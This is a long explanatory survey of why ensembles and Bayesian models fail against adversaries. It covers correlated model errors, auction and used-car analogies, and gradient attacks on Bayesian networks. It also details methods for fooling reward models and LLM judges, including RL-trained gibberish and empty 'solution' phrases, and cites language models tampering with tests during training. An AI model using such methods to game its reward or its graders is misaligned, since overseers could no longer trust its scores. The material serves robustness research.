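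Evidence from language models suggests that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company. Choosing better models therefore doesn't necessarily make a set of models more varied.

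Choosing models from different families seems to help little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims and measured how often both accepted a false one. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, this happens with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two judges with error rates of 10% and 5% would both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors were independent, and up to 5% of the time if their errors overlapped completely. The experiment read the verdicts of 15 models from their internal activity in two ways. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%. With the other method, shared mistakes rose from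 8.4% to 8.9%. The correlation accounts for only about half of the shared mistakes, and the judges' individual error rates account for the rest.

These two studies measure ordinary mistakes, while *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examines training that pushes a language model toward whatever an ensemble of reward models scores highly. In one experiment, a model meant to give helpful answers began to write lists. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparison data, but about 50% of the model's answers after training. The same happened with three of the individual reward models. The paper's explanation is that the ensemble's members are reliable near their training data but extrapolate in the same wrong way far from it, so their scores differ little where they should differ a lot.

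There is good evidence that the protection helps in ordinary optimization, where no adversary picks the options. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the experimenters picked the best of many answers by an ensemble's score, then checked the choice against a separate reward model that stood in for the truth. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, picking by the average eventually made the results worse, but using the lowest member's score or the average minus a penalty for spread did not. Afrin and Shihab also found that five judges chose slightly better answers to mathematics problems than one judge, although neither the lowest score nor a penalty clearly beat the plain average.

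Penalties work in these experiments because much of the error is specific to individual judges, and the search uses no special information about the errors they share. An adversary who knows the penalty can target the shared errors directly. Experiments on Bayesian neural networks show that adversaries can also keep the spread low by finding bad inputs about which a model is confident.

### Auctions and used cars

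Economists met the same problem in auctions. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes oil companies bidding for the right to drill on a tract of land. The oil is worth the same to all of them, and each has an unbiased estimate of how much there is. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, and it has usually overestimated. A rational bidder therefore has to estimate the tract's value given that it won the auction, which is lower than the value given its own estimate alone.

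In the normal model, suppose a bidder's own data give V = 1, its rivals have equally good independent data, and the highest estimate wins. The tract is then worth 0.66 on average if the bidder beats three rivals, but −0.19 if it beats fifty. The engineers who first described the curse in 1971 said that a company should feel "ill" if it won against 50 others.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* lists the winner's curse with the optimizer's curse under regressional Goodhart. Both arise from noise, but a careful analyst can correct the optimizer's curse using only their own data, while a bidder must also account for the information that led rivals to bid less. Even if the bidder's posterior is correct before the auction, it is wrong about the tracts the bidder wins, though the rivals aren't trying to harm anyone.

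Sellers can use what they know more directly. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market in which quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each owner knows their car's quality, but buyers know only the average. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so everyone would gain if every car changed hands. But at a price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p will sell. The cars on offer then have an average quality of p/2, worth 0.75p to a buyer. Since that is less than the price, no cars are sold at any price.

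A buyer who overlooks this makes the same mistake as an agent that trusts V. The average car has quality 1, so it is worth 1.5 to a buyer, and a price of 1.2 looks like a bargain. But the cars that owners will sell for 1.2 have an average quality of 0.6, so they are worth only 0.9 to the buyer on average. The buyer's estimate is correct for used cars in general but too high for the ones offered at that price.

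Akerlof's sellers do less damage than an adversary could. Each seller has one car and sells it if the price is high enough, so the buyer gets an average car from the lower part of the range. An adversary who could choose any car in the market would supply one of quality near 0.

### Should the agent count the offer as evidence?

A Bayesian can object that the agent in this argument miscalculates, because the fact that somebody offered x is evidence about x and belongs in D. Marginal Revolution University's *Asymmetric Information and Used Cars* illustrates this with Groucho Marx, who treated a club's offer of membership as bad news about the club. Once the agent updates on the offer, its estimate becomes E[U(x) | D, x offered], and the calibration guarantee applies to that estimate.

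The objection is correct in probability theory, but most agents don't compute the new estimate as their V(x). A reward model, for instance, gives a text the same score whether a customer wrote it in good faith or an attacker found it after a million attempts.

To correct the score, the agent needs information about the adversary that its data on x may not contain. In the normal example, an offer that scores 1 is worth 1 if it was picked at random, −0.09 if it is the worst of ten and −1.29 if it is the worst of 1,000. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the offer is the worst of 1,000 and a 90% chance that it is a random pick, it should value the offer at about 0.77. If refusing is worth 0, the agent should accept unless it thinks the chance that the offer is the worst of 1,000 is above 44%. These probabilities are part of the posterior, and if they are wrong, the adversary can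 exploit that mistake too. The calculation may also be intractable, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns of Bayesian estimates in general.

People find the correction difficult even when they know the relevant facts. Thaler reports an experiment in which participants bid for a company whose value to its owner was equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 a share. The owner knew the value and would accept any bid at least that high. The company was worth 50% more to the bidder, so the arithmetic is the same as for Akerlof's cars. A bid of $60, if accepted, buys a company worth $45 to the bidder on average, and every other positive bid, if accepted, also loses an average of a quarter of its amount. More than 90% of participants bid something, and most bid between $50 and $75, apparently because they reasoned from the company's average value of $75 to a bidder. In a later version, 69 business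 students played 20 rounds and saw the result after each one, but only five learned to bid a dollar or less.

Even a perfect correction may only replace the loss from overpaying with the loss of good trades. Akerlof's buyers can reason flawlessly about why a car is for sale, so they never overpay. But they also never buy a car, even though each one would be worth 50% more to them than to its owner. If buyers and sellers all knew only the average quality, and buyers had enough money, every car would be sold, for an average gain of half a unit of value per car. The sellers' private knowledge prevents these trades, and buyers can't recover them by updating on the offer.

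## Do Bayesian neural networks resist adversarial inputs?

In image recognition, an adversary needs no private information to have an advantage over the model. Anyone can see that a handwritten 7 is still a 7 after its pixels change slightly, so the attacker only has to find a change that makes the model misclassify it. Bayesian neural networks are a good test of whether averaging over hypotheses helps resist such attacks, because they do it explicitly. For several years, some researchers believed that this averaging made them inherently robust.

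A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Ordinary training settles on one value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network has a posterior over the weights instead, and its prediction is an average over that posterior:

V(x) = E[f(x, w) | D] ≈ (f(x, w₁) + … + f(x, wₙ)) / n

Here f(x, w) is the prediction of the network with weights w, D is the training data, and w₁ to wₙ are samples from the posterior. The formula has the same form as the posterior-mean estimate of value, with weight settings in place of hypotheses about what is valuable.

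Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a network of useful size. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which researchers regard as the gold standard, draws samples whose distribution gets closer to the true posterior the longer it runs, but it is practical only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand weights. Variational inference instead fits a simpler distribution, often a separate bell curve for each weight, which takes less computation but is less accurate.

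The usual attack relies on the model's loss, a number that is high when the prediction is wrong. The gradient of the loss shows how it responds to a small change in each pixel. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

Projected gradient descent is a stronger attack that takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and keeping every pixel within ε of its original value. To attack a Bayesian network, the attacker draws several networks from the posterior and follows the gradient of the loss of their average prediction. Many of the experiments below use MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits with pixel brightness from 0 to 1.

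### Why the gradients might cancel

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argued that this gradient vanishes in an idealized limit. Real images occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel combinations, and the argument depends on what happens just off that surface:

1. A large enough network with enough data fits perfectly everywhere on the surface. Moving along the surface leaves the loss at zero, so any remaining gradient points off it.
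2. The data don't constrain the network off the surface. For every network that fits the data, there is another that fits equally well and has the opposite gradient there.
3. If the prior is vague enough, both networks get the same posterior weight, and their gradients cancel in the average.

Suppose an input has two features that are always equal in real data. One network computes (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 5(x₁ − x₂) and another computes (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 5(x₁ − x₂), so they agree on all real inputs. If an attacker changes (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4), the first output rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and the second falls to −0.5, but their average stays at 0.5.

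The 2020 paper presented the cancellation as a theorem. Its successor, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), calls that result a conjecture. It proves the result for infinitely wide networks with independent normal priors, if the data lie on a flat surface. The individual networks remain vulnerable, because only their average gradient vanishes. In a small experiment with data on a line, the average gradient off the line was between 0.013 and 0.048 for Bayesian networks with 512 hidden units, compared with 0.123 for an ordinary network of the same width.

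The results on images looked much more impressive. Carbone and colleagues attacked 500 MNIST images with ε = 0.1 and 15 steps of projected gradient descent, and a Bayesian network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo still classified 97.0% of them correctly. Random changes of the same size reduced its accuracy to 85.0%. They took this as confirmation that the gradients had vanished. It was also a warning sign that the attack may not have been working, because an optimized attack should do more damage than random noise.

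### The re-evaluation

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the published code and found that the attacks had been far too weak. One error was that the attack code applied the softmax function, which turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, to outputs that were already probabilities. With ten classes, this reduces a probability of 100% to 23%, which makes the loss much less sensitive to the input.

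The code also averaged the gradients of the sampled networks' separate losses, instead of taking the gradient of the loss of their average prediction. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, two equally sensitive networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99. Averaging the gradients gives the first network 99 times as much influence as the second, although the first is already wrong. The correct calculation gives them equal influence. Finally, some raw scores were so large that numerical overflow turned many gradients into zeros.

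After correcting these errors, Feng and colleagues measured 2.19% accuracy under attack, compared with the reported 97.0%. For a network trained by variational inference, the figure fell from 93.8% to 0.07%. The coding errors may not explain the whole difference, because the new attack was also stronger, using 40 steps and ε = 0.3, the usual value for MNIST.

Feng and colleagues then trained their own Bayesian network, with about 100,000 weights sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It classified 99.26% of unaltered digits correctly but only 0.57% of attacked ones. They also trained an ordinary network of the same design, whose accuracy fell from 99.34% to 1.10%. Both networks did worse on attacked digits than random guessing, which would get 10% right.

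Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, allows a closer comparison because both teams limited the attack to changes of the same size (ε = 0.1). Carbone and colleagues reported 82.6% accuracy under attack for their Bayesian network, while Feng and colleagues measured 6.7% for theirs and 8.0% for an ordinary one. The networks differed in design, and Feng and colleagues' attack took more steps.

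There is still some disagreement about whether Bayesian networks resist small changes better than ordinary ones. The revised paper by Bortolussi and colleagues reports that with ε = 0.1 on MNIST, attacks failed on 86.4% of images for a Bayesian network and 33.4% for an ordinary one. However, the Bayesian network was less accurate before any attack, at 91.4% against 98.4%, and the paper's attack formula still averages the separate gradients. Feng and colleagues also tested smaller values of ε. They found that accuracy varied widely with random seeds and training settings, and saw no marked advantage for Bayesian networks. Any advantage against small changes is therefore uncertain, and it disappears when the attacker can make larger ones.

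### Why the theorem does not help in practice

Feng and colleagues dispute that the mathematics of the limit explains the experimental results, but they do not dispute the mathematics itself. Real networks have finite width and approximate posteriors, and real images need not lie on a flat surface. Carbone and colleagues themselves wrote that they had no rigorous way to tell how close a given network was to the limit.

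A gradient close to zero may not be enough to stop an attack. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each component of the gradient, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one if its signs are still informative. Even a gradient of exactly zero means only that very small changes to the input have almost no effect, and there could still be a bad input some distance away.

An attacker can also search for that input in two stages. Feng and colleagues attacked a classifier that approximates a posterior by randomly switching off parts of the network, and found that its gradients shrank during the attack. They therefore attacked the same network with nothing switched off, then used the resulting images to start an attack on the classifier's average prediction, which reduced accuracy to 2%.

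Cancellation removes only the parts of the gradient on which the sampled networks disagree. Their shared errors remain, and these appear to be large. The attacks in *Attacking Bayes* used just ten sampled networks at each step, but changes that fooled the ten generally also fooled the averaged predictions of 100 networks in the final test.

### Attacks on uncertainty

Even if an average prediction is wrong, the agent might notice that the networks behind it are uncertain. Smith and Gal claimed in 2018 that this uncertainty could help flag attacked images, based on tests with photographs of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found errors in these tests too. Part of the network was still in training mode, so its output for one image could depend on which other images were processed with it. The code had also clipped the noisy comparison images so severely that they all looked alike, which made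 the network's uncertainty about them misleadingly low. After Feng and colleagues corrected the errors, the method detected attacks no better than chance.

They also designed an attack that uses 40 steps to make the prediction wrong and another 40 to make it confident. To test detection, they mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, discarded the most uncertain ones at increasingly strict thresholds, and averaged the accuracy on the rest. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, a random one 50%, and one that always discarded clean images first 12.5%.

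On MNIST, three approximations to the posterior that need less compute than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had detection scores between 17.5% and 27.3%, so they were usually more certain about attacked images than about clean ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60.2% on MNIST but only 41.3% on images of clothing. For several of the networks, an attack aimed only at accuracy reduced detection nearly as much. The attacker found inputs on which the hypotheses agreed and were wrong, which is the weakness that theory predicts for penalizing spread.

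An attacker may also want to make a model less certain, for example so that it rejects good inputs or sends too many cases to a human. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) tested attacks that raise or lower uncertainty on a Bayesian network trained on digits. Before the attacks, the network was usually certain about digits and uncertain about images of letters, which it had never seen. Small changes to the digits made its uncertainty nearly useless for telling the two groups apart. Making the network confident about letters was harder, but changes of the same size to those images still almost erased the difference in uncertainty between the groups.

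Uncertainty is sometimes harder to manipulate. In a linear model with two unrelated features and 1,000 observations, the remaining uncertainty came mostly from noise in the outcome, which the attacker could not affect by changing the features. But when the two features had a correlation of about 0.98, an attack could raise the uncertainty even with 1,000 observations. The data contained few cases in which one feature was high and the other low, so an attacker could still find inputs the model had learned little about.

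### Attacks on expected utility

The method that Arce and colleagues developed is not limited to classification. It can push the posterior expectation of almost any smooth function g(x, y) toward a target, where x is the input and y is the uncertain outcome. If g is the agent's utility, then the attack acts directly on expected utility. Write μ(x′) for the expectation after the attacker changes x to x′, and G for the target. The attacker minimizes

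(μ(x′) − G)²

while keeping x′ within a distance ε of x. The gradient of this quantity is 2(μ(x′) − G) · ∇μ(x′), where

∇μ(x′) = E[∇g(x′, y) + g(x′, y) · ∇log p(y | x′, w)].

The first term inside the expectation is the input's direct effect on utility. The second is the input's effect on the outcome probabilities, and it points toward inputs that make high-utility outcomes more likely.

The attacker estimates μ(x′) from one batch of samples and its gradient from another, takes a step, and moves back within the limit if necessary. Using separate batches keeps the estimate of the product unbiased. The method needs only samples from the posterior, not a formula for it.

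Averaging over the posterior gives no protection by itself. In a linear model, for example, V(x) = m · x, where m contains the posterior means of the coefficients. If the attacker can change each feature by up to ε, the largest possible change in V is ε times the sum of the absolute values of those means. With 784 features, posterior means of ±0.1 and ε = 0.1, V can change by 7.84, even though each feature contributes only 0.01. The width of the posterior doesn't affect this result, so a Bayesian model is exactly as vulnerable as an ordinary one whose coefficients equal those means.

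The paper's main example is a winery that reports chemical measurements to a rating agency. The agency uses a small Bayesian neural network to predict quality y, and values a bottle at exp(y²/100) minus its production cost. With honest measurements, the expected value is about 1.4. The winery reaches its target of 3 by altering the measurements by a total distance of 0.5, which is assumed to be too small for routine checks to detect.

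The target is rather implausible. Even with no production cost, a bottle of known quality would need a score of about 10.5 to be worth 3, but the scores in the data ranged from 3 to 8. A simple check for impossible predictions might therefore have caught the fraud, although a winery could have passed the check by choosing a lower target.

In a separate experiment, the winery tried to change the whole distribution of predicted quality, aiming to double its mean and quadruple its variance. A change of distance 0.7 raised the predicted probability that quality exceeded 7.5 from nearly 0 to more than 0.9, so an agency that paid a bonus for top quality would have had little doubt about paying it.

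### Attackers with partial knowledge

These attacks assume that the winery knows the agency's model completely. Arce and colleagues repeated the attack on expected value with a winery that knew less. The target was again 3, about 1.6 away from the honest valuation. The table shows how far the valuation remained from the target after a change of distance 0.5.

| What the attacker lacks | Remaining distance |
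|---|---|
| Nothing | About 0 |
| The network's design | About 0 |
| The 4 least predictive of 11 features | 0.43 |
| Two-thirds of the training data | 0.73 |
| The 4 most predictive of 11 features | 1.36 |

Hiding the network's design gave almost no protection, because a different network trained on the same data had much the same weaknesses. Hiding the most important features worked far better. The paper calls the attack in that second case reasonably effective, but it closed only about 15% of the gap.

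An attacker that doesn't know which model the agent uses can handle that uncertainty as the agent handles uncertainty about value. It assigns probabilities to several models the agent might be using and attacks their weighted average. If it can see some of the agent's outputs, it can update those probabilities and improve the attack.

In one simple case, an attacker's incomplete knowledge of a model protected the model's uncertainty better than its mean prediction. Arce and colleagues gave the attacker of a linear model different training data and a different prior from the model's own. Small attacks on the mean worked about as well as they did when the attacker had the model's data and prior, but larger ones were less effective. They found no successful attack that increased the model's uncertainty, whatever size of change they allowed.

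### Adversarial training and certificates

Feng and colleagues regard adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacked inputs while it learns, as the only approach that has remained robust over time to attacks of the usual strengths. Bayesian networks can use it too. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) trained networks on several randomized kinds of attack, then tested them with a 50-step attack on MNIST. Under that attack, an undefended Bayesian network was 6% accurate, while one trained on the mixture was 70% accurate and lost no accuracy on clean images. A method that infers the original image from the altered one reached 81%, but reduced accuracy on clean images from 96% to 89%.

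Conventional adversarial training reached only 14% in the same test, but that baseline had trained on one-step attacks, so its score is weak evidence about stronger versions. When the networks predicted wine quality, the worst attack raised the undefended network's typical error from 0.75 to 22.5, but raised the error of a network trained against a learned attacker only from 0.79 to 0.96. The designers ran these tests themselves, and the history of the 97.0% result is a good reason for outsiders to repeat them.

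*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) similarly finds that, in Bayesian linear regression, a posterior designed to withstand attacks consistently beats the standard one when attacks occur. With some priors, it also predicts better on clean data.

The choice of prior may also matter for neural networks. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) compares several priors on medical data and finds that a normal prior led to the highest proportion of unsafe predictions under attack. But the attack used the one-step gradient method on each of 100 sampled networks separately. By the standards of *Attacking Bayes*, this attack is weak against the individual networks and hardly tests their average.

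A certificate avoids the problem of weak attacks by proving that no attack of a given size can succeed. In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), Wicker, Patane and colleagues divide the possible weights into small regions. For each region, they calculate the lowest and highest outputs that any allowed input could produce. Averaging these limits, weighted by each region's posterior probability, gives guaranteed bounds on the network's average prediction.

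For one photograph of a speed-limit sign, the probability of the correct class provably stays above 0.81 however an attacker changes the pixels, as long as no pixel moves by more than 2/255 of the brightness range. Uncertainty can also be certified. For a nonsense sign, no permitted change could raise the probability of either class to 0.75. These guarantees cover the entire approximate posterior, so they don't depend on which networks an attacker samples.

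The allowed change is small, though: less than 1/38 of the ε = 0.3 used on MNIST. The traffic-sign network had only two classes and 471,000 weights, and the method gave useful bounds only after adversarial training. *BNN-DP* (2023) bounds the average prediction another way, by working through the network one layer at a time.

Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, obtained bounds up to 40% tighter on a related quantity, the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is robust. They explain that certifying a Bayesian neural network is much harder than certifying an ordinary one because the calculation must search over weights as well as inputs.

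All these certificates cover only inputs close to one that the defender has already chosen. They would limit what the winery could gain by slightly altering a particular wine's measurements, but wouldn't stop it from searching for a different wine that the model overvalues and submitting it with accurate measurements.

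## How easily can outsiders find inputs that fool reward models?

A certificate of robustness to small input changes does little to protect a reward model, because an outsider can give it any text to score. This matters wherever a score decides what happens to text that strangers wrote. Developers use reward models to pick training data and moderate content, and search engines can rank pages with similar networks. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) point out in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that somebody who plants pages in a search index could exploit such networks to spread advertising, misinformation or malicious content.

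### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, built an attacker that sees nothing of a reward model except the scores it returns. The attacker is itself a language model, which writes by choosing tokens (words or pieces of words) from a numbered vocabulary. The attack repeats four steps:

1. The attacker writes an answer to a prompt.
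2. A fixed substitution, like a simple cipher, replaces the tokens with others and turns the answer into gibberish.
3. The reward model scores the gibberish as an answer to the prompt.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker so that it produces high-scoring texts more often.

Zhang and colleagues used the cipher because a language model normally explores only fluent text. They tried two versions. One looks up the attacker's token numbers in a different model's vocabulary, and the other randomly shuffles a vocabulary that the attacker and the reward model share.

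The attacker trained on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The test used 100 prompts from another collection, with eight answers to each, and an attack succeeded if it outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The main target, built on Meta's Llama, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of how well reward models recognize the better answer. A second target from the same series was built on Alibaba's Qwen.

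| Text | Llama target: mean score | Beats GPT-5 | Qwen target: mean score | Beats GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Attack, other model's vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

Random tokens scored badly, so these models don't reward text just for being strange. The cipher alone also achieved little. Before training, the attacker's shuffled texts averaged −18.15 on the Llama target and beat GPT-5's answers about 1% of the time. The attack succeeded because the search found unusual kinds of gibberish that score well. Since the attack also worked on new prompts, an outsider can run the search once and then produce as many texts as needed.

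Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 26.3 points implies odds of about 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish to GPT-5's answer. The usual training method does little to prevent such scores. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* explains that the comparisons used in training record which answer people preferred but not by how much, so a reward model's error can grow without limit even if its training succeeds perfectly.

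One pass of the attack over the training prompts takes 80,000 scores. A commercial service could refuse to supply that many, but anyone can download these two reward models and run the search in private. A person would immediately recognize the gibberish, so the main danger is to systems in which nobody reads the winning text.

A length limit might help a little. The texts that used another model's vocabulary were 2,048 tokens long, and when Zhang and colleagues cut them to 1,792 or fewer, their mean score stayed below GPT-5's. The last 256 tokens raised the mean from about 7 to more than 30. A limit of 1,792 tokens would have stopped these texts, but an attacker could train under that limit.

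### Readable answers that score too well

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, had already used reinforcement learning to find bad answers without a cipher. Their attacker works with two reward models, the target R₁ and a second model R₂ that provides another opinion. For each prompt it looks for an answer y that maximizes

R₁(y) − λR₂(y), subject to R₁(y) > T.

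T is the target's average score for an ordinary language model's answers to that prompt, and λ is a weight that is usually above 1. The attacker therefore favours answers that the target scores above average and the second model scores very badly. In a test where a larger reward model stood in for the truth, 93% of the attacks met a strict standard of success. This fell to 16% when R₁ and R₂ had equal weight, and to zero without the threshold T.

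Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Four people compared the attacker's answers with ordinary answers that the reward model had scored lower. They didn't know which method had produced which answer, and they judged the attacker's answer worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively. An older attack that swaps words for synonyms succeeded in only 13% to 20% of cases. Training a language model for too long on the reward model's score alone succeeded in 18% to 24%, because many of the language model's answers were still good apart from minor quirks.

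Each reward model had its own weakness. The smallest gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the mid-sized one to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation. To find these weaknesses, the attacker needed scores from the target and access to another good reward model, but not the target's weights.

Language models were less reliable than people at recognizing the attacks. For the 70-billion-parameter target, a 405-billion-parameter Llama model rated the attacker's answer as worse in only 24% of cases, compared with 83% for the human judges.

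### Language models as judges

Many developers use language models to mark answers. In one common setup, the judge reads a question, a reference answer and a submitted answer, then replies yes or no depending on whether the two answers match. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a weakness in this setup when a training run collapsed. The model being trained had started to give very short answers that announced a solution without giving one, and the judge kept accepting them.

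They then assembled ten empty answers. Some were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and others were stock phrases, in several languages, that introduce a solution without giving one. They tested a range of judges with these answers on five sets of questions about mathematics and general subjects. The table shows the percentage of empty answers that each judge accepted, on average and for the worst combination of answer and question set.

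| Judge | Average | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

This is about the weakest attacker possible, since it needs no search and can only submit an answer to the judge. The companies behind these judges have since released much stronger models, so the percentages may not apply to judges in use today. But larger models were not always harder to fool. Among the Qwen2.5 models that marked ordinary answers well, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted the fewest empty answers, and the acceptance rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

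Hiding the question from a judge can also make it harder to fool. When Zhao and colleagues showed the largest Qwen judge only the two answers, the share of empty answers it accepted fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a collection of general reasoning questions. A judge often needs to see these general questions to mark the answers properly.

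An attacker with more access to the judge can find more effective strings than the ten picked by hand. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) searches among short replies to which the judge assigns a high probability. On six judges with public weights, this search found strings that raised the false acceptance rate above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The hand-picked strings reached 54% to 72%.

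### Does averaging help?

Averaging reward models' scores should help against an attacker who has targeted only one model. The texts that Bukharin and colleagues found score well on the target but very badly on a second model, so their average score will often be low. Their attacks also failed to transfer between the 70- and 340-billion-parameter models, partly because the attack on the larger model looked for texts that the smaller one scored badly.

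An outsider can also target the average score of an ensemble of reward models. Zhang and colleagues' method needs only a score for each text, so an attacker could use it unchanged on an ensemble. Its success would depend on whether there are bad texts that all or most of the members overrate.

In *Helping or Herding?*, researchers pretrained five language models for each of three tasks, varying only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models for each task had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more about answers that one of them had picked as the best of many. Models that shared the picker's pretraining scored those answers higher than the other models did, which suggests that they had inherited some of the same errors.

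Ensembles therefore work better when their members differ in pretraining. In one test, reward models chose the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared the choices with a starting model's summaries. The choices won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% with one whose members did not.

Even reward models that were pretrained separately shared some faults. Training against an ensemble of them led to too many lists, and it doubled both the length of summaries and the amount of text they copied from the original. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and less likely to contain numbers. An outsider could exploit faults like these without searching for inputs that fool the reward model, for instance by padding a summary.

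The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so each ensemble member's scores for a given prompt can all be shifted by any constant. These shifts don't affect which answer has the highest mean score across members, but they make the median and the lowest score meaningless. *Helping or Herding?* solves this problem by training each member to keep the sum of the two scores in every pair close to zero.

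A more basic difficulty is that a Bayesian reward model's average score, the posterior mean, can be identical to the ordinary model's score. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied the Laplace approximation to the small set of extra weights that developers add when they adapt a large model. This gives every answer a bell curve of possible scores centred on the ordinary score, so a text that fools the ordinary model fools the posterior mean just as badly. Any protection has to come from a penalty for uncertainty, like the one the health agency subtracted from its scores.

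Yang and colleagues tested this by choosing the best of up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, using a larger reward model as the measure of true quality. When they chose by the ordinary score, quality eventually fell as the number of answers grew. The penalty improved the results considerably. But gibberish that scored 26 points above a good answer would still win unless its penalty was more than 26 points larger. An outsider who sees the adjusted scores can also search for texts with small penalties, much as attackers of Bayesian image classifiers found images that the classifiers labeled confidently but wrongly.

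Some measures of uncertainty can be low even for a text unlike anything in the training data. *RewardUQ* describes reward models that predict a variance along with each score, but this variance captures noise in people's choices, which can be small for such a text. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a newer design that infers a posterior over rewards from a few examples supplied at the time of use. This makes the reward model easy to adapt, but an outsider who can supply some of the examples might be able to adapt it too.

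The simplest kind of averaging is to take several votes from one judge. Zhao and colleagues had two Qwen2.5 judges reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. The average acceptance rate for empty answers fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter judge, but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Because they introduced reasoning and voting together, the test doesn't separate the two effects. But voting alone can increase errors. If a judge wrongly accepts an answer 70% of the time, and its verdicts are independent, a majority of five accepts it 84% of the time.

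More recent results also show that averaging several reward models gives only partial protection. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained language models on programming tasks that allowed them to cheat, for example by tampering with the tests of their code. A Llama model cheated in 3.8% of cases before this training, 56.9% after training with a single reward model, and 40.6% after training with the average of several.

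It is also hard to predict how often an entire panel will fail. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 result that the correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all of them fail together. For example, suppose three judges are each wrong half the time and no two judges' errors are correlated. All three could be wrong at once in a quarter of cases, or never.

In all these experiments with ensembles and Bayesian reward models, the search was part of the developers' own training or selection. Such searches usually stay close to ordinary text, because they either choose among a language model's normal answers or penalize the model for drifting too far from its starting point. Zhang and colleagues removed that penalty. An outsider has no reason to apply it, so averaging may help less against an outsider than these experiments suggest.

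### Training on the attacks

Disagreement between reward models can also help developers find and correct faults. Bukharin and colleagues found that the correlation between disagreement and true quality was only −0.05 for ordinary answers, but −0.70 for the attacker's answers. The second correlation is stronger partly because the attacker's search favours answers that the second model scores badly. The weak correlation for ordinary answers fits an earlier finding by Gleave and Irving, reported by Afrin and Shihab, that choosing training examples by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random.

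Because large disagreement was a useful sign of a bad answer, Bukharin and colleagues could label the attacks without asking people. They paired each attack with an ordinary answer that had an above-average score, marked the ordinary answer as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again.

After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. The new reward model's accuracy on an earlier version of RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, and language models could train on it two to three times as long before their answers got worse. The process took three times as much computing as ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

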